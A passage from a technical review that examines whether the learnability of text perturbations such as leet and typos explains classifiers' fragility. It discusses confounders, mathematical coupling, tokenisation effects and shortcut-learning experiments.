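The perturbations are not entirely separate observations either. Leet and look-alike letters, which were highly learnable, both replace letters with characters of similar shape. Suppose that their eight pairs are the most learnable and the least robust of the 32, and that learnability and robustness are unrelated within these eight and within the other 24. The expected rank correlation would still be −0.56 over all 32 pairs, and −0.61 over the 28 pairs on Yelp. So a large part of the reported correlations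 could arise because replacing letters with look-alike characters is both easy to learn and harmful. The Yelp correlation of −0.821 suggests that other factors also contribute, but checking this would require recomputing the correlations without the two perturbations.

### Comparing perturbations and comparing models

The correlations above mix two readings of the claim, one comparing perturbations and the other comparing models. Learnability depends on the model as well as the perturbation, and sometimes differs greatly between models. On IMDB, the average learnability of word shuffling was 0.594 for TextRNN and 1.766 for BERT, on a scale that goes up to 3. If both curves jumped from 0 to 1 at some threshold, those averages would put TextRNN's threshold at *p* = 0.25 and BERT's at 0.017, so BERT would need about a fifteenth as many shuffled reviews. (Real curves rise more gradually, so this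 is only an indication of scale.) If the claim holds across models, BERT should therefore lose more accuracy to shuffled words than TextRNN does.

A link between learnability and vulnerability across models is plausible, because a model that makes little use of word order should be poor at distinguishing shuffled reviews from intact ones and should also lose little performance when the order changes. But TextRNN and BERT differ in design, size and pretraining, so a single comparison between them could match the prediction for many reasons. The three transformers are closely related, and RoBERTa is essentially BERT with a revised pretraining procedure. Four models have only 24 possible orderings, so chance alone would produce the exact predicted order of losses for one perturbation about 4% of the time. Repeating the comparison for all eight perturbations adds evidence only if the models'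 order varies between perturbations.

Pooling can also hide a pattern that runs in the opposite direction. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Member | Average learnability | Robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | −4 |
| A | 2 | 1.1 | −3 |
| A | 3 | 1.2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1.8 | −14 |
| B | 2 | 1.9 | −13 |
| B | 3 | 2.0 | −12 |

The rank correlation over all six rows is −0.54, not far from the IMDB result. Within each group it is +1.

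The same six data points, in two groups of three, can fit either of two cases. In the first, the groups are two models, each tested on three perturbations. For each model, the most learnable perturbation is the least damaging, the reverse of what the study set out to explain. The pooled correlation is negative only because model B learns every perturbation faster than model A and is also more fragile in general. In the second, the groups are two perturbations, say typing errors and leet, each applied to three models. Every model learns leet more easily than typing errors and loses more accuracy to it, as the claim predicts. But the model that learns leet fastest loses the least accuracy to it.

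Averaging within each group favours one comparison and discards the other. This is one reason why *Repeated Measures Correlation* warns that averaging can mislead, even though it may solve the problem of dependence. A better analysis would compute the correlation across perturbations separately for each model, and the correlation across models separately for each perturbation. Mixed-effects regression does something similar in one step by letting each group of measurements have its own baseline. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) uses it to analyse how altered prompts affect the accuracy of seven language models.

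Zhang and colleagues plotted the robustness of each pair but did not tabulate the values, so readers cannot calculate these separate correlations from the paper. Presumably the result comes mostly from differences between perturbations, since the seven or eight perturbations, which range from doubled punctuation to leet, differ more than the four models, three of which are similar. If so, the study supports the claim about why some perturbations do more damage than others but provides little evidence about why some models are more fragile, even though the published sentence is about models.

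### Why the gain from augmentation is not a second confirmation

The correlations between learnability and the gain from augmentation are even stronger than those with robustness, and it is tempting to count them as further support. But the two outcomes have a term in common. Let *A*₀ be a model's accuracy on clean text, *A*₁ its accuracy on perturbed text, and *A*₂ its accuracy on perturbed text after training with augmentation. Then

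robustness = *A*₁ − *A*₀

gain = *A*₂ − *A*₁.

*A*₁ is added in the formula for robustness and subtracted in the formula for the gain, so anything that lowers *A*₁ makes robustness worse and the gain larger, regardless of what augmentation does.

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 92%, and three perturbations lower it by 2, 10 and 30 points. The table shows two ways augmentation might work.

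| Loss before | *A*₁ | *A*₂ if augmentation restores all to 91% | Gain | *A*₂ if it recovers half of each loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 91 | 1 | 91 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 91 | 9 | 87 | 5 |
| 30 | 62 | 91 | 29 | 77 | 15 |

If augmentation restores accuracy to 91% every time, the model ends up equally accurate on all three perturbations. If it recovers half of each loss, the worst perturbation remains the worst by a wide margin. In both cases, the gains follow the same order as the original losses. If learnability also follows that order, its rank correlation with the gain is 1 either way, so the correlation can't be used to tell whether augmentation works better on learnable perturbations.

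Medical researchers call this mathematical coupling. It arises when they test whether patients who start out worse improve more, because improvement is the later score minus the starting score. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the standard demonstration, in which *X* and *Y* are unrelated random numbers but *X* still has a correlation of about −0.71 with *Y* − *X*. This can lead to a mistake much like the one at issue here. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* explains that a researcher might conclude that a drug works better for patients with high blood pressure when the correlation would be there regardless of any treatment effect. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* reports that many trials of blood-pressure drugs found such a link, and that it disappeared under apparently appropriate analysis.

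For classifiers the coupling may be stronger than in the standard demonstration. Within one model *A*₀ is the same for every perturbation, so robustness is just *A*₁ minus a constant. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives the general formula for the correlation between a starting score and the change that follows:

correlation = (*kc* − 1) / √(1 + *k*² − 2*kc*),

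where *c* is the correlation between the starting and the final scores, and *k* is the spread of the final scores divided by the spread of the starting ones. With *c* = 0 and *k* = 1 this gives the −0.71 above. If augmentation works well, accuracy afterwards will vary much less between perturbations than it did before. With *k* = 0.2 and *c* = 0, the correlation between robustness and gain is −0.98.

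Learnability comes from separate training runs and shares no term with the gain, but its correlation with the gain follows largely from its correlation with robustness. Suppose that robustness and gain have a correlation of −0.95 on IMDB. Since learnability and robustness have a correlation of −0.643, the correlation between learnability and gain must then lie between 0.37 and 0.85. Checking whether it is positive is therefore a weak test, because it could not have been zero or negative.

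Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection: a perturbation that does more damage leaves more room for improvement. They reply that room for improvement is not the whole explanation, and the reply has some merit. The gain equals the original loss minus the loss that remains after augmentation, so if learnability correlates more strongly with the gain than with the original loss, a natural explanation is that less damage remains for the more learnable perturbations. The correlation with the gain is larger in absolute value on all three datasets, by 0.11, 0.03 and 0.06, but these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the correlations.

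Evidence from machine translation also suggests that the size of the original loss does not fully determine how much of it training can remove. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) put one grammatical error into each sentence where they could and measured how far translation quality fell. For an English-to-Spanish model that they had trained further on clean text, wrong articles, wrong noun numbers and wrong prepositions each lowered a quality score by 0.84 to 0.88 points. Training on sentences with the errors reduced these losses to 0.06, 0.17 and 0.23 points respectively. To relate this difference to learnability, we would need to know whether the model also found wrong articles easier to learn, as measured by average learnability.

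A cleaner test correlates learnability with *A*₂ − *A*₀, the loss that remains after augmentation. If augmentation works especially well against learnable perturbations, that loss should be smaller for them. Dividing the gain by the original loss does not solve the problem. In the example where every perturbation ends at 91%, the shares recovered are 50%, 90% and 97%, so the most damaging perturbation still appears to benefit most.

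### Newer and larger models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on newer or larger models. The evidence for the correlation therefore comes from one study, whose models are old and small by current standards.

A replication is still needed because perturbations harm current models to very different degrees. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changing words or adding context to a question lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as those of open-weight models, while padding the prompt had little effect on that model. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, random perturbations lowered accuracy relative to the baseline by about 7% for GPT-5-nano and about 36% for Gemma-2-2B.

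The closest recent work measures how far a perturbation moves a model's internal representation, which is related to, but different from, how easily a new classifier could detect the perturbation. Labiosa and colleagues compared two language models' representations of maths problems with and without typos, using three kinds of typo. The model whose representations moved more was the more robust one. At the final layer, the divergence was 0.066–0.105 for Llama-3-8B and 0.016–0.023 for Phi-3.5, where 0 means that the two representations point in the same direction. Llama-3-8B still solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved without typos, compared with 60–72% for Phi-3.5.

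Within a single model, the relation was reversed. In the deeper layers of Phi-3.5, problems that the model failed because of typos and similar changes had diverged more than those it still solved, typically by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. A pooled correlation can hide this kind of reversal. It does not refute the claim about learnability, because the comparison involves only two models and distances inside different networks may not be comparable. But it is a reason not to assume that a relation within a model also holds between models. The three kinds of typing error also had the same order of divergence in both models, so the six measurements are not independent evidence about perturbations.

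Measuring learnability requires retraining the model, so a replication would need open weights or a service that lets outsiders train the model further. It would also have to decide how to define robustness for the many current models that classify texts from a written instruction alone, because the 2022 study defined it for classifiers trained on clean task data. Adding perturbations would help more than adding seeds. With 30 sufficiently different perturbations and the same correlation of −0.643, the confidence interval would run from about −0.81 to −0.37 even if all the models agreed completely about every perturbation. Measuring learnability for ten models at a single well-chosen value of *p* would then take 300 training runs, compared with 256 for one seed of the original IMDB curves. Ten models would also be enough to examine the comparison between models separately.

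## Observational evidence on other explanations of the damage

A larger replication would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show what causes it. A third variable may make a perturbation both easy to learn and harmful. Plausible candidates are the size of the change, how much it disrupts the way a model splits text, the model's earlier exposure to similar noise, and the model's general quality. Most research on these candidates measured their effect on robustness but not on learnability, so it can make a candidate more or less plausible but cannot establish whether it explains the correlation.

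A single confounder would have to be fairly strong to explain the whole correlation between learnability and robustness. If a variable influences both and nothing else connects them, their correlation is roughly the product of the variable's correlations with each. To produce the −0.643 that Zhang and colleagues found on IMDB, the variable would need a correlation of about 0.8 with learnability and −0.8 with robustness. Two unrelated confounders would need only about 0.57 and −0.57 each, because their products add.

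### The size of the change

A perturbation that changes more of a text leaves more traces for a model to detect, and it also destroys more of the information a classifier uses. In the 12-word sentence that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate their perturbations, leet alters nine words and the typing-error rule alters one ("rarw" for "rare"). Comparing leet with typing errors therefore partly compares how much of the text each one changes.

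A given kind of perturbation clearly does more damage when it is more severe. Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, report results for 12 image classifiers under 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. One of them, ResNet-50, was 76.0% accurate on clean images, 60.1% at the mildest level and 18.8% at the most severe. Similarly, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that performance declined steadily as the rate of typos rose.

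The size of a change is a poor predictor of the damage it does when the changes are of different kinds. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied 15 corruptions to photographs and compared the share of its clean performance that an object detector kept with the average change in the pixels. The two had an unexpected positive correlation of 0.45, so the corruptions that changed the pixels most tended to do less harm. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave its local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels but drastically reduces performance.

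Structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, did correlate with retained performance in the expected direction, at 0.48. Both correlations are weak, and with only 15 corruptions the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about −0.08 to 0.78 for the earlier measure and from −0.04 to 0.80 for structural similarity. The results still count against any simple rule that damage grows with pixel change.

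Text has no pixels to measure, so it isn't obvious whether swapping two words is a bigger change than misspelling one. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) tried to put text changes on a continuous scale in *PerturbScore*. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which an experimenter can shift by any amount. For each altered text, they searched for the smallest shift in the original's embeddings that moved the model's output as far as the altered words did, and used the length of that shift as the score.

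One of their examples shows why counting edits is not enough. They replaced five words in a news item about a battery recall in two ways. Replacements chosen to fool the classifier changed its prediction from science and technology to business, with 81% confidence. Random replacements left the prediction unchanged, with 90% confidence, although the two versions were almost equally close to the original on a standard measure of similarity in meaning (0.951 and 0.947). Across all their settings, the number of replaced words had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the score, while a network they trained to predict the score from the text reached 0.84 to 0.95.

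PerturbScore cannot serve as the measure of perturbation size here because it defines size by how far the model's output moves, which is very close to the damage that size is supposed to explain. Controlling for it would remove much of the variation in damage, and that alone could make the correlation with learnability vanish. A count of altered letters or words is cruder but does not depend on how any model responds.

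### Broken words

Zhang and colleagues suggest that leet and look-alike letters are easy to learn because they disrupt tokenisation, the splitting of text into subwords or other units. They did not measure how much either perturbation disrupts tokenisation, so this explanation is a conjecture.

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has a vocabulary built from strings that are frequent in some body of text. Leet spellings are usually too rare to be in it, so a tokeniser that separates letters from digits may cut "d3l1gh7" into d, 3, l, 1, gh and 7. Look-alike letters have a similar effect, because a letter such as ầ is so rare in English that few long tokens contain it. Some tokenisers represent it as two or three bytes, and others replace the whole word with a single "unknown" token. The last case shows most clearly how tokenisation could affect both the ease of learning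 a perturbation and the classifier's vulnerability to it, because a text full of "unknown" tokens is very easy to recognise and has also lost its informative words.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing random characters disrupted the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as dropping whole words at the same rate of corruption. They also tested nine models that represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. At judging whether two sentences are similar, the models kept 87–89% of their clean performance when 10% of words were dropped, but only 51–63% when 10% of characters were changed.

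Part of this contrast again arises because the perturbations alter different amounts of text. Changing each character with probability 0.1 alters about 41% of five-letter words, whereas dropping words at the same rate removes 10% of them. The gap is much smaller per edit, with one changed character disturbing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one dropped word disturbing 1.0 to 1.7.

In another experiment, Tao and colleagues kept the share of altered characters constant but grouped them into longer runs. This halved the disturbance per token, from 0.73 to 0.36, and the nine models responded more alike, with the standard deviation between them falling from 14.3% to 5.6% of the mean. Models that share a tokeniser also resembled one another more than the full group of nine did. Tokenisation therefore seems to explain much of why models differ under character noise.

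Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence, in *TokSuite*, that the tokeniser itself affects robustness. They trained 14 language models with the same design, starting point and mixture of training data, but different tokenisers. They then tested the models on simple questions in five languages, altered with typing errors, look-alike letters and other changes that affect the tokens. The model that reads single bytes was substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenisers, and so was one whose tokeniser looks ahead before choosing how to split the text. All 14 had trouble with unusual character formatting.

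Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text differed between models. They trained the byte-level model on about 100 gigabytes and the model with the Gemma-2 tokeniser on 471. If anything, this makes the result more convincing, because the byte-level model was more robust despite being trained on far less text.

Broken tokens don't explain all of the damage, though. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that disturbed equally many tokens, editing a whole word moved a model's representation about three times as far as editing a character, presumably because removing a word also removes its meaning.

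The table shows average learnability on IMDB as the mean of the figures that Zhang and colleagues published for the three pretrained models.

| Perturbation | Three pretrained models | TextRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Leet | 1.93 | 2.46 |
| Look-alike letters | 1.88 | 2.09 |
| Shuffled words | 1.70 | 0.59 |
| Abbreviations | 1.64 | 2.22 |
| Random capitals | 1.61 | 2.04 |
| Typing errors | 1.58 | 1.56 |
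| Altered white space | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| Doubled punctuation | 1.31 | 2.05 |

The pretrained models learned word shuffling more easily than typing errors, although shuffling leaves almost every token intact and typing errors break words up. Broken tokens therefore cannot explain why shuffling is easy to learn, though they may well explain why leet is.

A cleaner test would keep the visible text the same and change only where the tokeniser splits it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses this kind of change, with typos as a comparison. Measuring how learnable such a change is and how much damage it does would show what tokenisation contributes on its own.

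### Earlier exposure to similar noise

A model pretrained on text with many typos may have learned what they mean, so new ones should harm its performance less. This exposure could either raise or lower learnability. If pretraining taught the model to represent "teh" and "the" alike, the difference would be hard to detect, and exposure would lower both learnability and damage. But pretraining might instead teach the model to recognise careless spelling, because doing so helps it predict what comes next. Exposure would then raise learnability while lowering damage, which would weaken the correlation that Zhang and colleagues found.

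They suggest that exposure during pretraining may be one reason why pretrained models are slow to learn doubled punctuation and altered white space. As a rough check, TextRNN, the only one of the four models without pretraining, should learn both perturbations more easily than the others. On IMDB, it learned doubled punctuation more easily (2.05 against 1.31) but white space less easily (0.88 against 1.52). Both patterns recur on Quora, but on Yelp TextRNN learned white space more easily. Since TextRNN also differs from the other models in design, these figures are weak evidence for or against the conjecture.

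Training experiments show more directly that exposure affects robustness. Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT to give sentences of similar meaning similar representations. For one copy, half of the matching pairs consisted of a sentence and the same sentence with altered characters. When 10% of characters were changed, this copy kept 59% of its performance on clean text, and the other kept 52%. The benefit did not extend to dropped words. Further training on noisy text also made generative language models more stable. Tao and colleagues did not measure learnability, so their experiments do not show whether exposure also affects it, as confounding would require.

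Exposure and tokenisation are hard to separate, because a tokeniser's vocabulary reflects the text used to build it. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "teh", which is more likely to be a single token in a tokeniser built from web text with many such typos than in one built from carefully edited text. A model trained on that web text with that tokeniser would have seen the typo in training and would also receive it as one token.

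### The general quality of the model

A better model might learn everything faster, including how to recognise a perturbation, and also withstand noise better. Model quality would then increase both learnability and robustness, which is the opposite of the correlation in the 2022 study. It would therefore hide a link between learnability and fragility rather than create one.

The study defines robustness as a difference in accuracy, which is a problem because a poor model has less accuracy to lose. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They used vision transformers that sorted images into ten classes, with a narrow layer of 10, 5, 3 or 2 numbers just before the output. The narrower this layer, the lower the models' accuracy on unaltered images. Stevinson and colleagues then tested the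 models on common corruptions, such as blur, and on adversarial changes, which an algorithm tailors to the model to make it fail.

| Width of layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Loss (points) | Share kept | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 11.9 | 87% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 12.7 | 85% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 11.7 | 85% | 12.9% |
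| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 7.4 | 87% | 11.5% |

Across the models, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, but every model kept about the same share of its clean accuracy. If damage is measured as the difference between clean and corrupted accuracy, the worst model therefore appears the most robust. If poor models are also slow to learn a perturbation, differences in model quality would produce the negative correlation after all under this measure.

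Accuracy under attack was low throughout. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that low capacity alone does not explain adversarial vulnerability, because if it did, accuracy under attack would have followed clean accuracy, as the corruption results did. The argument is reasonable, but guessing among ten classes already gives 10% accuracy, so a weaker attack would have left more room for differences between the models to appear. Still, the contrast between the attack and corruption results shows that findings about one kind of robustness need not carry over to another.

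However, the share of the clean score that a model keeps on corrupted images is not always constant. Michaelis and colleagues tested one object detector with four different image-processing networks. As its clean score rose from 36.3 to 41.3, its score on corrupted images rose from 18.2 to 23.4. The loss stayed close to 18 points, while the share kept rose from 50% to 57%. A better model can therefore count as more robust by the ratio but not by the difference, so a correlation with learnability should ideally be computed both ways.

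Model size may help even when clean accuracy is equal. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested each language model only on examples it answered correctly without typos, so every model started from 100%. The larger models still lost less accuracy as typos accumulated. In the experiments with different tokenisers, however, the choice of tokeniser mattered more than the number of parameters, and the differences between tokenisers persisted across model sizes.

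### Other predictors of robustness

Even if none of these variables is a confounder, another property of a model may predict its robustness as well as learnability does, or better. Ho and colleagues proposed one that can be measured without corrupted images or further training of the classifier. They reasoned that the classes should form well-separated groups in a robust model's internal representations. To test for this, they clustered each classifier's representations of clean images using two standard algorithms, without using the labels. They then calculated the extent to which each cluster consisted of a single class, and divided the result by the classifier's accuracy.

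Across the 12 models, the clustering indicator accounted for 87% of the variation in robustness to corruption, measured as the share of accuracy each model kept. A simpler indicator based on distances within and between classes accounted for only 27%. For robustness to two kinds of adversarial attack, the clustering indicator accounted for at most 66% and 44% of the variation.

Clean accuracy alone accounts for about 71% of the variation in the same published figures, so much of the clustering indicator's 87% may simply reflect model quality. Ho and colleagues also compared seven indicators on the same 12 models, and the best of the seven will tend to do worse on new models. The indicator gives each model a single value, so it is an alternative to learnability for explaining why some models are more fragile than others, but it cannot explain why leet harms a given model more than typing errors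 do.

Properties of the training data may also explain the damage. Stevinson and colleagues trained small artificial networks that compressed information about seven classes into two numbers, which made the classes interfere with one another. They varied only the correlations among the inputs. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and an attack designed for one network fooled another 5% of the time. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When one pattern of correlation ran through all the classes, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

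The data thus predicted which weaknesses the networks would share, not how much accuracy a text classifier loses to typos. If the finding extends to text, models trained on the same reviews may have similar weaknesses because of those reviews, in which case four such models would provide less evidence than four independent ones.

### What the 2022 study held fixed

Zhang and colleagues reduced all their datasets to 50,000 examples, with equal numbers of each label, and trained every model for the same number of steps. Within each dataset, all the models learned from the same texts. They did not equalise any of the four candidate confounders. But some of these automatically stay fixed in one kind of comparison, so different confounders could affect each of the two readings of the claim.

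| Variable | Comparing perturbations within one model | Comparing models on one perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the visible change | Varies | Fixed |
| Disruption of tokenisation | Varies | Varies |
| Earlier exposure to similar noise | Varies | Varies |
| General quality of the model | Fixed | Varies |
| Dataset size, label balance, training steps | Fixed | Fixed |

Size is probably the most serious threat to the comparison between perturbations, and it is also the cheapest to examine. Anyone with the perturbed texts can count the altered letters and tokens without training a model, and then calculate the correlation that remains once size is taken into account. If *a* is the correlation of size with learnability, *b* its correlation with robustness and *r* the original correlation, the remaining one is

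(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If *a* were 0.65 and *b* were −0.65 (invented values), the IMDB correlation would shrink from −0.643 to −0.38. Eight perturbations are too few to adjust for more than one or two variables in this way. It would be better to apply each perturbation at several strengths and compare leet with typing errors at strengths where both alter the same number of words.

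## Controlled experiments with cues placed in the training data

Statistical adjustment can account only for measured confounders. An experimenter who builds the training set can instead plant a cue in it, choose how easy the cue is to read and how reliably it predicts the label, and test whether the trained model uses it. These experiments study shortcuts, so they provide only indirect evidence about the claim on fragility.

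### Two features that agree in training

Lovering and colleagues started from a known failure. A version of BERT trained to classify whether one sentence implies another wrongly labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". Every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, and 90% of the training examples with this kind of overlap were labeled as implications. Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. It is therefore unclear why a model would use word overlap, the weaker feature, when a better one is available.

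The experiment reduces the problem to two features. The task feature determines the label by definition, and the shortcut only accompanies it in training. In the artificial version, the inputs are sequences of ten numbers and the shortcut is the presence of the number 2. If the task is to say whether the first and last numbers match, there are four kinds of input, shown here with four numbers instead of ten.

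| Kind | Example | First and last match | Contains 2 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 2 11 7 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Neither | 7 5 11 12 | No | No | 0 |
| Shortcut only | 7 2 11 12 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Task feature only | 7 5 11 7 | Yes | No | 1 |

If the training set contains only the first two kinds, the rules "first equals last" and "contains a 2" both fit every label. The experimenter can then replace a share of the training set with shortcut-only examples, which contradict the second rule. After training, the model labels new shortcut-only sequences. A model that relies on the 2 will wrongly label them 1, so its error rate on them measures its reliance on the shortcut.

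The other quantity is relative extractability, the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the task feature. Easier features have shorter descriptions, so a ratio above 1 means the task feature is easier than the shortcut.

### Easier task features need less evidence

When the task was to detect the number 1, the relative extractability was 1.26. The network made no errors on shortcut-only sequences once these made up 0.1% of the training set (200 of 200,000 sequences). When the task was to compare the first and last numbers, the relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples contradicted the shortcut.

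Lovering and colleagues then built 20 training sets of English sentences for a model to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one group of sets, the task feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and a typical shortcut was that the grammatical sentences began with certain words, such as "often". For each set, they recorded the smallest share of shortcut-only examples at which a model classified sentences almost perfectly, and correlated this share with relative extractability.

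| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the task feature was relative to the shortcut, the less evidence against the shortcut the models needed before they relied on the task feature. When the task feature was clearly easier, the models used it even if the training data contained no such evidence.

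If the 20 training sets were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT and −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2. The true uncertainty is larger because the sets come from only three grammatical constructions. The correlations also depend somewhat on the measure. When Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with the area under the loss curve, the correlations for the four pretrained transformers were between −0.56 and −0.81, but the recurrent network's correlation vanished. That network could learn only 11 of the 20 task features even without a competing shortcut.

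In most cases the ratio predicted the models' behavior better than the extractability of either feature alone. Average learnability doesn't account for how easily the model learns sentiment. This makes little difference when comparing perturbations within one model, since the sentiment task is the same each time. But a model that learns leet quickly may also learn sentiment quickly, so comparing models by learnability alone could mislead if competition between the features matters.

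Lovering and colleagues set the share of shortcut-only examples themselves, so its effect on reliance is causal. But they varied extractability only by choosing different features, which also differ in other ways. For instance, a network has to remember something over the whole sequence to compare the first number with the last, but not to spot a 1. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown extractability to be a cause. They suggest training a model on another task that makes a given feature easier to extract, then checking whether its reliance on that feature changes.

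### The same preference under reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) applied the same design to reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for its output instead of a correct answer to imitate. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a film review to continue. A second model scored the sentiment of the text, and GPT-2 received a high reward for positive text if the opening contained the task feature and for negative text if it did not.

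| Task feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Shortcut-only share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" or its absence | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign after a hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign before a hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
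| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The last column gives the share of training openings that had to be shortcut-only before GPT-2 earned a high reward on new shortcut-only openings. This share falls as the task feature becomes relatively easier to extract. Cruz and colleagues also report a statistically significant positive correlation between relative extractability and reward when training contains no shortcut-only openings, but they plot it without giving a coefficient. A second setup, with a reward based on toxicity, showed the same tendency over four tasks with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42.

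The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles exchanged. Without shortcut-only openings, the two tasks have essentially the same training data, in which a dash and an even number of spaces always occur together. GPT-2 learns to use the dash in both cases. Its behavior counts as a failure in the first row and a success in the last only because the experimenters define the task differently. The two rows clearly show a model relying on the easier of two equally predictive features, but they are not independent data points.

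At the 50% share in the first row, GPT-2 probably learned to write negative text after every opening rather than to count spaces. Negative text earns a high reward on three quarters of the training openings at that share, and a model that always writes it will earn a high reward on every shortcut-only opening. Cruz and colleagues suggest this explanation because the reward on openings with both features dropped sharply. They also discarded runs in which GPT-2 failed on openings with neither feature, on the grounds that training had not worked. This rule is reasonable, but it could make the pattern look tidier than it is.

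### Setting ease separately from predictive power

To show that ease of learning itself matters, an experimenter needs to make the same feature easier or harder to extract without changing how reliably it indicates the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues did this with artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it.

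Each example starts from two numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*꜀ for the task feature. The label is positive or negative, and the predictivity of a feature is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. The model does not receive these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = *α*ₛ *z*ₛ *w*ₛ + *α*꜀ *z*꜀ *w*꜀,

where *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are random directions of length 1, and the amplifications *α*ₛ and *α*꜀ set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. Doubling *α*ₛ makes the shortcut more prominent but never changes the sign of *z*ₛ, so the shortcut predicts the label exactly as well as before.

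Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible because the shortcut carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier. They gave both 900 test points that covered all combinations of the two features evenly, and measured how much more closely the answers followed the shortcut than the task feature. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's.

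When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, they relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when it was amplified 64 times as much as a task feature that was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature. Networks without a nonlinear step between their layers had little bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced one.

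Hermann and colleagues also derived the bias for very wide networks with two layers, using a mathematical approximation of training called the neural tangent kernel. A linear network of this kind has no availability bias. A network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

amplification × *μ*,

where *μ* is the distance of the feature's class averages from zero. It is 1.28 for a predictivity of 90% and 1.04 for 85%. On this account, the network favours the less predictive feature as soon as its amplification is 1.28/1.04 = 1.24 times that of the other. This threshold should not be taken literally. The derivation assumes that examples lie close to their class average, and the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so it gives the direction of the bias but says little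 about its size.

Linear networks are not always immune. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed them without assuming that examples lie close to an average. They considered data in clusters, most of which share a misleading attribute, as when 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water. If the cluster averages are perpendicular, the weight that a trained linear network gives to the direction of one cluster is, apart from its sign,

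π*m* / (*σ*² + π*m*²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* the distance of its average from zero, and *σ*² the average spread within clusters. Suppose *m* = 1, and one cluster has 95% of the data and another 5%. With no spread, both weights are 1. With a spread of 1, they are 0.49 and 0.05. The network also learns the direction of the larger cluster faster, so speed of learning and final influence go together. In this analysis, though, a feature becomes easier to learn because more examples share it, which also changes what the data say about the label. The separation that Hermann and colleagues achieved is missing.

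The effect of availability extends to images. Hermann and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied on it too much even if it was the less predictive shape. They also trained networks on photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. These networks classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the training images had larger birds, or backgrounds that were grey or missing patches. Removing patches probably also removes some information about the background, so these changes separate ease from predictive power less cleanly than amplification does.

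The amplification experiments are the best evidence that making a feature easier to read makes a network rely on it more, because Hermann and colleagues changed the amplification and nothing else about the data. They treated amplification as a form of availability but did not measure how many examples a network needs to learn each feature. It is therefore still an assumption, though very likely a correct one, that amplification makes a feature faster to learn. An experiment that also measured average learnability would connect the two literatures directly.

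### The preferred feature depends on the amount of data

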